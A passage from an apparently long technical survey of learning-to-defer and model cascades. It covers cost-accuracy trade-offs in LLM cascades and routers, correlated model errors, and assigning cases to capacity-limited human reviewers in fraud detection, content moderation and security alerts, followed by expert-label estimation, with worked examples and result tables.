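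The best score still varies by benchmark with newer models. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared nine scores on five benchmarks, using eight models, including GPT-4o and MiniMax-M2.7. On three benchmarks, the best score for two-model cascades was trained on representations of the question and answer to predict the benefit of passing the question on. On the other two, a plain average of token-level uncertainty beat every trained score, narrowly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and by a clearer margin on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

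### Cost and accuracy on language models

Much of the early interest in language-model cascades came from *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023). Its system queried up to three commercial models in turn, and a small separate model scored each answer. On financial headlines, it accepted GPT-J's answer if the score was above 0.96, then J1-L's if the score was above 0.37, and otherwise used GPT-4. FrugalGPT matched the best single model on three datasets at 98.3%, 73.3% and 59.2% lower cost. A table in the paper lists GPT-4's input price as \$30 per 10 million tokens, but the text uses a price equivalent to \$300 for the same number of tokens. These savings hold only if any mistake affects all the prices by the same factor.

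Bouchard's two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model within the same budget. Some of this gain arises because a cascade can use budget that a single model would leave unused. In the invented example, a budget of 7 units per case covers only the small model. The cascade is 7.2 points more accurate than that model, but passing cases to the larger model at random would also gain three points.

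A third model rarely helped. Allowing more than two models failed to improve average accuracy in 118 of Bouchard's 135 comparisons, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. An identity that Bouchard proves helps to explain this. For two models with accuracies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the gain over random passing, averaged over all deferral rates, is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

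Here $A_1$ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence for its own answers, and $A_2$ is the AUROC of the same confidence for the large model's answers. The second term reduces the gain when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. In the example, $A_1$ is 0.747 and $A_2$ is 0.721, so the average gain is 3.15 − 1.05 = 2.1 points. If the small model's confidence were unrelated to the large model's errors, the large model would correctly answer 95% of the cases it received, and system accuracy would be 94.3% instead of 92.2%.

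Bouchard tested this explanation with simulated confidence scores. When the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model added 0.44 to 1.07 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gain disappeared when the scores mostly reflected how hard the question was for the other models, even though the AUROC stayed at 0.9.

Routers have had mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine published methods and a commercial router, OpenRouter, on a collection covering 21 datasets and 33 models. Several recent methods, including OpenRouter, did not beat the best single model or reliably cut costs without losing accuracy. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists the benchmark's averages for routing among small models: 68.0% for the best single model, 71.9% for the best router and 91.6% for a perfect choice on every question.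 Choosing the best model for each dataset in hindsight gives 73.1%, so the routers may have learned little beyond which model suits which subject. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the leading routers were right only about a quarter of the time.

The perfect-choice figure is an upper bound that no working router has come close to. The same caution applies to *The Capability Frontier* (2026), which calculates that a perfect router could make 54% fewer errors than the best single model, or match its quality at 85% lower cost.

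Some cascades now gain accuracy at a higher cost. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reports a learned cascade that averaged 68.8% accuracy, 3.7 points above GPT-5 and 1.0 above the strongest competing router, but it cost more than either. Savings are clearer in narrow tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), cheap models graded answers and passed doubtful comparisons to large language models. On seven datasets, the cascades matched the best large judge for 5.6% to 46.8% of its cost. On another dataset, the best cascade sent 98.5% of comparisons to a large model, so it saved almost nothing.

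Passing on more cases can also lower accuracy. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested a three-stage cascade that started with its most accurate member. Passing 20–30% of items to the second stage worked best for three kinds of invented content, but for a fourth, passing on any items at all made the results worse. Such results are difficult to compare across papers because researchers use different performance measures and different sets of models even on the same benchmark, according to a survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026).

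### Falling prices and stronger small models

If all prices fall by the same factor, a cascade saves the same percentage but less money. If only the large model gets cheaper, the percentage falls too. When the large model's price drops from 20 units per case to 5, the cascade costs 2.5 units per case, and the saving drops from 65% to 50%. Below about 1.4 units, using the large model for every case is cheaper than the cascade.

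Improving the small model makes the cascade more accurate but reduces its advantage over the small model alone. Suppose the small model becomes right on 98% of the cases it keeps and 78% of the cases it passes on. The cascade then reaches 95% accuracy, the same as the large model alone, and still costs 7 units. But the small model alone now reaches 92%, almost the accuracy of the old cascade, for 1 unit. The cascade's gain over the small model shrinks from 7.2 points to 3, and many users may not want to pay for it.

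Bouchard also varied the prices of the intermediate models while keeping those of the cheapest and most expensive models fixed. With real confidence scores, adding a third model still slightly lowered average accuracy on four of the five benchmarks under all nine price patterns. The experiment did not include a general fall in prices.

### Adding a person, and the errors nobody flags

In a three-way system, a person takes the cases about which the large model is also unsure. The multi-expert losses of Mao and colleagues cover such systems in theory. Suppose the large model passes ten of its 30 cases to a person. It is right on 97% of the 20 it keeps and would be right on 70% of the other ten, while the person is right on 90% of those. The system gets 65.8 + 19.4 + 9 = 94.2% right. If the person costs 200 units per case, the average cost is 27 units. The large model alone is more accurate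 and costs less. Starting with the large model and sending the person the same ten cases would give 97% accuracy at an average cost of 40 units.

The three-way system does poorly because the person never sees most of its errors. Of the 5.8 errors per 100 cases, 4.2 are confident answers from the small model, which reach the user without warning. Another 0.6 are answers from the large model in cases where its confidence was too high for the case to be passed to the person.

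Asking a second model to confirm each answer catches only some of these errors, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often agreed when both were wrong, especially if both were accurate overall. Two models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

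Models may also be highly confident in these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports average confidences of about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude models on wrong answers they shared. This is weak evidence, because the comparison included only 12 such questions and the overlap was not statistically significant.

Shared errors matter most when a system calls a person only if two models disagree. Suppose both models from the original example answer 100 questions with four options each. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, they would give the same wrong answer to about 0.25 questions on average. But if four of the large model's five errors are on questions the small model also gets wrong, and the models pick the same wrong option on 87% of such questions, about 3.5 wrong answers reach the user because the models agree. To find out how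 often this happens, the operator needs people to check a random sample of the answers on which the models agree.

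## Sharing out cases when reviewers are few

The decision rules so far treat each case separately, as if the expert could review any number of them. When a team has more cases worth deferring than it has time to review, the system has to choose those where review helps most.

### A price on reviewer time

Let $g_i$ be the gain from reviewing case $i$, which is the model's expected loss on that case minus the reviewer's. The review takes $t_i$ minutes, and the reviewer has $B$ minutes in total. With $r_i=1$ for a reviewed case and 0 for any other, the system should maximise

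$$\sum_i r_i g_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i r_i t_i \le B.$$

Suppose that instead of a time limit, the system faces a price $\lambda$ for each minute. It then maximises $\sum_i r_i(g_i-\lambda t_i)$, which it can do one case at a time, by reviewing a case when

$$g_i > \lambda t_i.$$

When the required gain per minute, $\lambda$, is zero, reviewers check every case with a positive gain. As $\lambda$ rises, the cases with the lowest gain per minute drop out first, so the operator can raise it until the remaining cases fit into the available time. If they fill that time exactly, no other selection does better, because each selected case gains more than $\lambda$ per minute and the others gain at most $\lambda$. For reviews of equal length, $\lambda$ works like $c$ in the earlier deferral rule, except that the workload determines its value.

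In an invented example, 100 cases of each of five kinds arrive in one day. The reviewer has 400 minutes and needs two minutes per case, so they can review 200 of the 500 cases.

| Kind | Model right | Reviewer right | Errors avoided by reviewing all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 55% | 58% | 3 |
| Q | 65% | 85% | 20 |
| R | 70% | 72% | 2 |
| S | 80% | 96% | 16 |
| T | 90% | 97% | 7 |

The system avoids 23 errors if the reviewer takes P and Q, the cases the model is least sure about, and 36 if the reviewer takes Q and S, the cases with the largest gains. Sending the reviewer only the cases whose gain exceeds a threshold leads to the second choice for any threshold between 0.07 and 0.16 errors per review. With time for 250 reviews, the threshold would be exactly 0.07, and the reviewer would also take half of the T cases.

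Review times can change the order. If each S case takes eight minutes, its gain per minute falls to 0.02, compared with 0.035 for T. The reviewer should then take Q and T, which avoids 27 errors. Spending the second half of the day on S instead would cover only 25 S cases and avoid 24 errors in total.

Ranking cases by the model's uncertainty is enough to choose which ones to review if the reviewer is equally accurate on every case and every review takes the same time. A cascade requires only the first condition.

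### Assigning cases jointly

With several reviewers, the system also has to decide who takes which case. Suppose reviewers A and B each have time for one case, and their chances of being right are as follows.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 90% | 60% |

If each case goes to the best free reviewer on arrival, A takes case 1 and B has to take case 2, for 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55 expected correct answers. Assigning the cases jointly gives case 1 to B and case 2 to A, for 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. A is more accurate on both cases, but by only 5 points on case 1, compared with 30 on case 2.

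The system can produce the same assignment by subtracting a fixed penalty from A's value on every case. With a penalty of 0.10, case 1 is worth 0.85 with A and 0.90 with B, so it goes to B. Case 2 is worth 0.80 with A and 0.60 with B, so it goes to A. Any penalty between 0.05 and 0.30 works. If the penalty is based on past workloads, the system can assign case 1 before case 2 arrives, instead of having to collect a batch of cases first.

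### Fraud alerts at Feedzai

Leitão and colleagues, who work on fraud detection at Feedzai and its partner institutions, criticized standard learning to defer in 2022, partly because it ignores limits on reviewers' capacity. If one analyst is better than everyone else on every purchase, the standard rule sends that analyst all the deferred purchases. They suggest reserving such an analyst for the hardest cases, where colleagues are most likely to err. The two-reviewer example shows that the analyst's lead over those colleagues matters more than difficulty, since on some hard cases the best analyst may do no better than anyone else. The critique is a position paper with no experiments.

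A later Feedzai team built a system with explicit limits on each analyst's workload. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, call it DeCCaF. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, and another model estimates how likely each analyst is to be right. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once. Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the estimated probability that party $j$ (an analyst or the classifier) is right on case $i$, let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if that party gets the case and 0 otherwise, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases for analyst $j$. The solver finds

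$$\max_A \sum_i\sum_j \hat p_{ij}A_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i A_{ij}=H_j \text{ for each analyst}, \quad \sum_j A_{ij}=1 \text{ for each case}.$$

The paper's formula has "arg min", but the text describes a maximum. The operator sets $H_j$ separately for each batch, so nobody has to retrain the system when an analyst is absent. Solving such problems exactly can take a very long time, but in these tests, searching for more than 60 seconds brought no significant improvement. Alves and colleagues weight each training case by the cost of getting it wrong.

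Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF only offline, with synthetic cases and simulated analysts. The cases came from a public set of a million bank-account applications generated from anonymised real ones. Each scenario had nine analysts. To simulate their answers, the researchers flipped the true label with a probability that depended on the application and on the score of an alert model, which selects applications for review.

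The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts, counting a missed fraud as 1. The first column is the share of honest applications that the alert model flags, and the second is the cost of a missed fraud relative to the cost of rejecting an honest applicant.

| Honest applications flagged | Relative cost of a missed fraud | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-versus-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
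| 5% | 88 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 88 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 17.5 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 3.5 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

The one-versus-all baseline sends each case to the analyst with the highest estimated accuracy, or to the next best if that analyst has no capacity left. This resembles assigning cases in order of arrival, so some of DeCCaF's advantage may come from assigning them jointly. But the baseline also estimates each analyst's accuracy with a separate model, while DeCCaF uses one model for the whole team. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

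DeCCaF also depends on good estimates of the analysts' accuracy. When a missed fraud cost 88 times as much as a wrong rejection, these estimates were worse than chance at ranking the analysts' right answers above their wrong ones. In the first row of the table, DeCCaF beat random assignment in only 14 of 25 test runs. The tests also fixed in advance how many alerts went to the classifier and each analyst, at about a tenth apiece, so they don't show how well the system would decide how much to automate.

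Joint assignment could be unfair to the analysts. If the best analyst gets the hardest cases, that analyst's measured accuracy may fall below a colleague's. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those.

Fraudsters also change their methods, which can make old estimates of who is likely to be right unreliable. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) propose two methods that switch between deferral policies according to epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce. Such a system might use its estimated gains on familiar applications and a simpler rule on a new type of fraud. Both methods allow for capacity limits and unequal costs, and they report that both outperformed existing methods on fraud detection.

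### When deferred cases wait in a queue

Many operations run continuously, so deferred cases queue for review. Suppose a moderator reviews posts in order and spends ten minutes on each. A post deferred at 9:00 makes one deferred at 9:01 wait nine minutes, even if the first would gain little from review and the second would gain a lot. If the moderator is busy until noon, every post deferred that morning delays all the later ones.

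In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) cite 2023 figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. They say that a common practice is to review posts whose expected harm lies between two fixed thresholds. This causes long delays in busy periods and leaves reviewers with spare time in quiet ones.

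Their own rule compares the gain from review with the length of the queue. Let $c$ be the harm that a post does in each period it stays online, with a negative value for a benign post. Without a review, the platform has to treat all posts of type $k$ alike. Keeping them loses $E[\max(c,0)]$ per period on average, and removing them loses $E[\max(-c,0)]$. Let $r_k$ be the smaller of the two, $\ell_k$ the number of periods for which people view such a post, and $Q_k$ the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The system sends a new post to review when

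$$\beta\, r_k\ell_k > Q_k,$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. The queue length acts as the price of review, so the price rises and falls with the backlog without anyone having to forecast it.

Suppose posts of one type have a harm of 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their expected harm is zero, so they are as borderline as possible, and $r_k$ is 0.5. Posts of another type have a harm of 10 with probability 0.3 and −2 with probability 0.7. Their expected harm is 1.6, so the platform would remove them and lose an average of 1.4 per period by removing benign posts. If both types last ten periods and $\beta=1$, the system defers a borderline post when fewer than five of its type are waiting, and a post of the other type when fewer than 14 are. A rule based on expected harm would prioritize the borderline posts, although reviewing them gains less.

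Lykouris and Weng compare their rule with an idealised benchmark that has the same review capacity, and prove that the rule's average excess loss grows at most with the square root of the longest post lifetime. If the platform relies only on the model or only on people, the excess loss can grow in proportion to that lifetime. They also consider a platform that must learn how harmful each type of post is. It sees a post's true harm only after a review, so it sends reviewers some extra posts whose labels would improve later decisions, but never keeps more than one of these posts waiting. The evidence for these rules is limited to proofs and simulations in which reviewers always judge correctly.

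Language models with human backup face the same problem. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the optimal rule for a model whose accuracy at a given confidence level is $h$. If an error costs $c_e$ and $b$ questions are waiting at time $t$, the system should defer when

$$c_e(1-h) > M_t(b).$$

Here $M_t(b)$ is the fee for a review plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one question to the queue. In the paper's main experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each waiting question costs 0.03 per round. The experts have a 35% chance of finishing a question in each round. For the last round, the paper's formulas give a threshold of 69% accuracy when the queue is empty, 35% when four questions are waiting and 9% when seven are. The optimal policy never uses a threshold above 69%, so an answer with 70% accuracy always goes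 straight to the user.

In practice $h$ is unknown, and the system gets feedback on an answer only after an expert has reviewed it. A few correct answers early on could lead the system to overestimate its accuracy at some confidence level. It would then stop deferring questions at that level and never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues' method, KL-PBD, therefore uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as evidence accumulates. This makes the system defer more at first, although it still defers less when the queue is long.

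They tested the method in a simulated queue with experts who always gave the right answer. The questions came from two mathematics datasets and a medical one, and two small Qwen models each answered every question 20 times. A model's confidence was the share of its answers that agreed. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy, and the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers matched. On these questions, a policy that treated the share as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the excess cost of the best version of KL-PBD. On the mathematics questions, agreement was more informative, and the same policy was generally competitive with the original version of KL-PBD. Taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts could answer every question before the next one arrived.

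### Security alerts with analyst feedback

A security operations centre monitors an organisation's network for attacks and may receive over 10,000 alerts a day. In *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, Jalalvand, Chhetri and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 weeks at a centre with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who spends 48 minutes of each hour on reviews. A critical alert takes 4.5 minutes to review and a harmless one takes 1 minute, so the analyst can check ten critical alerts or 48 harmless ones an hour.

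Four classifiers together assign each alert a severity. A separate network then decides whether to accept that severity or defer the alert to an analyst, and learns from the analyst's answers. When it defers, it gains between 1 point (for a harmless alert) and 9 points (for a critical one) if the analyst corrects the severity, and loses 5 if the analyst confirms it. Ignoring later rewards, it should defer an alert that may really be critical if the classifiers' chance of being wrong is above 5/14, or 36%. For an alert that may really be harmless, the threshold is 5/6, or 83%. The 5-point penalty thus discourages unnecessary use of the analyst's time, but it stays the same whatever the backlog or the length of the review.

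On CICIDS2017, a public network-traffic dataset, the paper reports 100% accuracy on critical alerts, compared with 60% for a simpler system that defers when fewer than three of the four classifiers agree. But the 100% covers only the alerts that the deferral network processed before the analyst's time ran out. These were 63% of the critical alerts and 10% of all alerts. If the classifiers are as accurate on the rest as they are overall, accuracy on all critical alerts is about 86%, still far above 60%. Across alerts of every severity, however, the same calculation puts the simpler system slightly ahead, with about 96% accuracy compared with about 94% for the new one.

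The new system also sorts alerts by predicted severity before deciding which to defer. Jalalvand and colleagues describe no such sorting for the simpler system, so its lower accuracy on critical alerts may be partly due to the order it handled them in. Results were better on another dataset, UNSW-NB15, where the classifiers recognised every harmless alert and the analyst could concentrate on the rest. The deferral network processed 98% of all alerts, and accuracy on the critical ones it processed was 98%, compared with 86% for the simpler system. As the network learned, deferrals fell from 16 an hour to 10.

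Jalalvand and colleagues used the datasets' true labels in place of a real analyst's answers, because keeping skilled staff in an experiment for weeks would have disrupted their work. Earlier research on the problem also relied on simulation. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, lists a 2019 study of alert selection under limited analyst capacity and a 2022 study of analyst feedback, both tested on simulated alerts. Using true labels assumes that analysts are always right, which is particularly important here because the system stores each answer and reuses it whenever the same alert returns. If an analyst marked a real attack as harmless, the system would dismiss identical alerts until somebody corrected the entry.

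## Missing, scarce and outdated data about the expert

The simulated analysts in most of these experiments can answer any case, and their skill never changes. Standard training makes similar assumptions about real experts. Mozannar and Sontag's method requires a true label and the expert's answer for every training case, and it assumes that the expert will answer new cases in the same way. With several experts, each one has to answer every training case. Ten radiologists reading 50,000 films each would produce 500,000 readings, which would take over 16,000 hours at two minutes per reading.

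### Filling in missing answers

If the expert has answered only some of the training cases, a developer can estimate whether the expert would be right on the rest. The developer doesn't need to guess which wrong label the expert would give, because the deferral loss depends only on whether the expert is right. Mozannar and Sontag train a network on the answered cases to predict whether the expert errs, use its predictions to fill in the other cases, and then train the deferral system on all of them with the cross-entropy loss.

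They tested this on CIFAR10H, which has about 50 crowd workers' labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they drew the expert's answer at random from those labels, which made the expert right 95.2% of the time. They used half of these images, with the expert's answers, for training and the other half for testing. The 50,000 ordinary training images had no expert answers, so the system had only about 240 expert mistakes to learn from.

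| Method | System accuracy | Coverage | Classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in the expert's errors | 96.29% | 51.7% | 99.2% |
| Training without expert answers, then fine-tuning on the answered half | 96.03% | 60.8% | 98.1% |
| Comparing separate confidence estimates | 95.09% | 79.5% | 96.1% |

The confidence baseline did slightly worse than the expert alone. Filling in the errors beat the expert by about one point but sent the expert 48% of the images, compared with 21% for the baseline. If each deferral counts as more than about 0.043 errors, the baseline as tested has the lower total loss.

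Filling in yes-or-no answers also loses information. The expert was right on 91% of cat pictures. If the network can't distinguish the cat pictures the expert gets wrong from the others, it will predict "right" for all of them, and the filled-in data will make the expert look perfect on cats. A developer can avoid this by using the estimated probability, 0.91, in the loss instead of a 0 or 1.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) represents missing expert answers as probabilities throughout training. It gives each expert a network that predicts that expert's answers, and alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current networks to compute the probability of each possible missing answer and the probability that each party is the right one to decide the case. The second retrains the networks on those probabilities. Because the steps repeat, later rounds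 can correct poor early estimates. But the method also shifts its estimate of a missing answer towards the true label, and the shift is larger for experts it is more likely to choose, so it may overrate those experts.

Nguyen and colleagues deleted expert answers at random and measured the system's percentage accuracy, averaged over all coverages. For CIFAR-100, they simulated two experts, each always right on ten broad categories and wrong half the time on the other ten. The experts were two pathologists for Chaoyang, a set of colon tissue images, and eight annotators for MiceBone.

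| Data | Answers missing | Using only recorded answers | Guessing missing answers first (FixMatch) | Probabilistic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | none | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Chaoyang | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Chaoyang | 70% | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone | none | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
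| MiceBone | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| MiceBone | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

On CIFAR-100, the probabilistic method recovered nearly half the accuracy lost when 70% of the answers were missing. The MiceBone results are harder to interpret because deleting answers improved them. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to annotators whose accuracy differed between training and test images. With complete records, the system favored an annotator who was right on 86.6% of training images but only 84.5% of test images. The best annotator on the test images reached 87.6%, which is only 3.1 points higher, so a bad choice of annotator probably doesn't explain the whole four-point improvement.

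The method needs one network per expert, which raised training time on MiceBone from 4.4 to 12.8 GPU-hours. *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* (2025) describes an approach that needs no expert answers on the training images.

### When experts answer only the deferred cases

Deleting expert answers at random creates an easier problem than the one found in practice, where a system usually collects expert answers only on the cases it defers. Leitão and colleagues point out that filling in missing answers fails when the answered cases differ systematically from the unanswered ones. Fraud analysts, for instance, mostly see purchases the model is unsure about.

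Suppose a clinic gets 20 hard films and 80 routine ones a day. The classifier is right on 60% of the hard films and 95% of the routine ones, and the radiologist on 70% and 97%. The system defers only the hard films, so the radiologist's accuracy in the clinic's records is 70%. A network trained on those records to predict the radiologist's accuracy may predict 70% for routine films too, in which case the system will keep classifying those films itself. It will get 90 films a day right, while the radiologist would get 91.6 right by reading all 100.

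The system never defers routine films to the radiologist, so it can't correct its underestimate of the radiologist's accuracy on them. An overestimate wouldn't last as long. If the network wrongly predicted that the radiologist was 99% accurate on routine films, the system would defer them, and the new answers would soon show the true figure. A deployed system is therefore more likely to keep underestimating its experts than to keep overestimating them.

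If the clinic learns true labels only from the radiologist's reviews, the classifier's record becomes one-sided as well. The clinic then has labels only for hard films, where the classifier is right 60% of the time, compared with 88% across all films. Dervovic and Cashmore warn in *Model Evaluation in the Dark* that leaving out unlabelled cases can bias an evaluation in this way. They propose filling in the missing labels many times, which gives a range of plausible values for each accuracy measure instead of a single number.

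Leitão and colleagues conclude that a clinic can't use standard methods to retrain a deferral system on its own records, or to upgrade an existing system that defers by confidence. They suggest reinforcement learning, which is designed to learn from feedback on only the actions it chose. However, any such method has to explore by sometimes deferring a case it would normally keep.

Exploration takes time and can cause errors. The clinic needs about 280 routine readings to estimate an accuracy of 97% to within about two points. If it defers 5% of routine films at random, collecting those readings takes 70 days. If the radiologist is right on only 90% of routine films, the readings add about 14 errors. The clinic could instead give the radiologist 280 old films with known outcomes. That takes about nine hours and harms no patients, but the result is useful only if the radiologist reads old films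 as carefully as new ones.

### When there is no independent truth

All these estimates compare the expert's answer with a label treated as the truth, but that label is often an expert's opinion too. If a hospital uses one radiologist's readings as the labels, that radiologist is right 100% of the time by definition. If deferring carries no penalty, the optimal rule then defers every film to the radiologist, even if some of the readings are wrong.

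A majority vote reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of three independent readers with 80% accuracy, each agrees with the majority on 84% of films, so measured accuracy is four points too high. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, measured accuracy rises to 92%, although their true accuracy is still 80%.

The Chaoyang labels are a majority vote of three pathologists, who agree with it on 91%, 87% and 99% of images. These figures imply that one pathologist disagreed with the other two on about 23 of every 100 images, and that the third pathologist was the one who disagreed on only one of them, so the labels are nearly the same as the third pathologist's answers. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a system free to choose among all three sent the third pathologist 46% of the test images and reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 96.4% when the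 pathologists shared the work equally. These results can't show whether the third pathologist is better at recognising disease or just tends to be in the majority.

In other fields, the true label exists but is observed only after certain decisions. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a shop finds out whether a purchase was fraudulent only if it accepts the payment. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose an analyst declines 30 of 100 purchases, and 7 of the 70 approved ones are fraudulent. The analyst was right on 63 approvals and may have been right on any number of the 30 refusals, so the analyst's accuracy lies between 63% and 93%.

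Leitão and colleagues list three partial remedies:

- **Comparing analysts at equal refusal rates.** If a colleague with similar purchases also declines 30 but approves only 3 fraudulent ones, the colleague is more accurate. This works only if the shop doesn't give one of them harder cases.
- **Filling in labels where experts agree.** If experienced analysts would all decline a purchase, the shop can label it as fraud. But any prejudice they share then becomes part of the truth used to judge them.
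- **Learning from rewards.** An approved purchase brings revenue or a loss, and a declined one brings zero, so the shop always knows the reward of the decision it took. The method they cite still requires a human decision on every training case.

### Experts who change, come and go

Even a complete and accurate record can go out of date. Suppose a radiologist got 800 of 1,000 films right, then took a course and got 90 of the next 100 right. The combined record gives 81%, which is too low if the improvement is real. The last 100 films alone give 90%, but with a margin of error of about six points. Discarding old answers helps the system follow changes in skill but leaves it less data for each estimate.

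*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns while it works. In each round, the system receives a case and a list of available experts, then either labels the case itself or asks one of them. It finds out only whether that choice was right and what it cost, so after giving a wrong label it isn't told the right one.

The system usually takes the option (a label or an expert) with the highest score. To keep learning about the others, it picks an option at random with probability $\min\{1/2,\ t^{-1/3}\}$ in round $t$. That probability is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round one million, which gives about 148 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds and 15,000 in the first million. With ten labels and three experts, on average ten of every 13 random choices are labels, and at most one of the ten labels is right. A hospital could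 hardly give patients random diagnoses, so it would have to limit the random choices to experts.

Dang and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the system's expected total loss minus that of the best fixed scoring rule chosen with hindsight. Over $T$ rounds, regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, so average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as $T^{-1/3}$. With a thousand times as many rounds, the bound on the average is one tenth as large.

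The bound also grows with the number of labels and experts, $N$, roughly as $N^{3/2}$. For 13 options, with every other constant set to 1, the bound falls below one error per case, and so becomes informative, only after about 110,000 cases. The theorem requires a single linear rule to be the best available in every round. The rule can use time as a feature to follow a steady improvement in skill, but it can't follow arbitrary changes. The pattern of change must also be independent of the system's choices, which excludes a radiologist who tires because the system sends too many films.

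Regret grows only as $\sqrt T$ under an extra condition, but this result is of little use for deferral. The condition requires one option to have nearly all of the total score in every round, where a label's score is its probability and an expert's score is one minus the expected cost of asking. Because the label probabilities sum to 1, no expert can have more than half of the total. The condition can therefore hold only when one label is almost certain and every available expert's score is close to zero. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical regime and don't claim that it holds in their experiments.

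The method was tested on 100,000 news stories with four topics and three simulated experts. Each expert knew two topics and guessed on the others, and both their topics and their availability changed over time. The experts the system chose to ask had high accuracy. These tests used a different update rule from the one in the theorem and more exploration, with about 6,100 random choices.

### Correcting an expert's answer

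So far, the system has used an expert's answer exactly as given. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, let it adjust the answer first when the task is to predict a number. If the model predicts $f$ and the expert answers $h$, the final prediction is

$$\hat y = h + \Delta(h-f),$$

where $\Delta$ is a correction learned from earlier answers. The system chooses the function $\Delta$ before it pays for the answer, then applies it to whatever the expert says.

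Suppose a weather service's forecasts are two degrees too high on average, with random errors whose variance is 1. Their average squared error is 4 + 1 = 5. The user's own model has an average squared error of 3, and the service charges a fee per forecast equivalent to 0.5 units of squared error. A system that has to use the forecast unchanged should never buy it. Subtracting two degrees cuts the average squared error to 1, for a total of 1.5 including the fee, half that of the model alone.

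A correction can also be more accurate than both the model and the expert when neither is biased. If the model and the expert have independent errors and a mean squared error of 4 each, the correction $\Delta(h-f) = -(h-f)/2$ gives the midpoint of the two predictions, which has a mean squared error of 2. No correction can remove the part of an expert's error that cannot be predicted from the answer and the features.

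Montreuil and colleagues give an exact condition for when correcting an expert's answer lowers the total cost. Let $\Gamma$ be the squared error that the best allowed correction removes from the answer, and let $\kappa$ be the extra cost of using the uncorrected answer, including the fee, compared with the best option that involves no correction. The condition is $\Gamma > \kappa$, and the reduction is $\Gamma-\kappa$. For the weather service, $\Gamma = 4$ and $\kappa = 5.5 - 3 = 2.5$, so the reduction is 1.5.

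Another problem is that the system has to learn the correction from forecasts it buys. If it has learned to subtract only half a degree, the service's forecasts still have a squared error of 3.25 and a total cost of 3.75. They look worse than the free model, so the system may stop buying them and never learn the rest of the correction. Montreuil and colleagues counter this by favouring experts whose corrected error is still uncertain, and by giving less weight to observations from these uncertain cases when estimating that error.

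Across four data streams, the method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used answers unchanged, with an advantage of 1.7% to 7.3% over the best of them. On two streams, it requested an answer in every scored round, so those results show the value of correcting answers but give little evidence about when to ask. On one weather stream, the advantage was about 8% at the lowest price and 0.2% at fifty times that price, when the system hardly ever asked.

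The experts were trained models or simulated sensors, not people, and the system saw the true outcome after every round, which a hospital often does not. The guarantee also assumes that asking an expert for an answer does not change the answer. This assumption could fail if, for example, a doctor learned that the hospital subtracts two from every estimate and started adding two to compensate.

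## How people decide the cases handed to them

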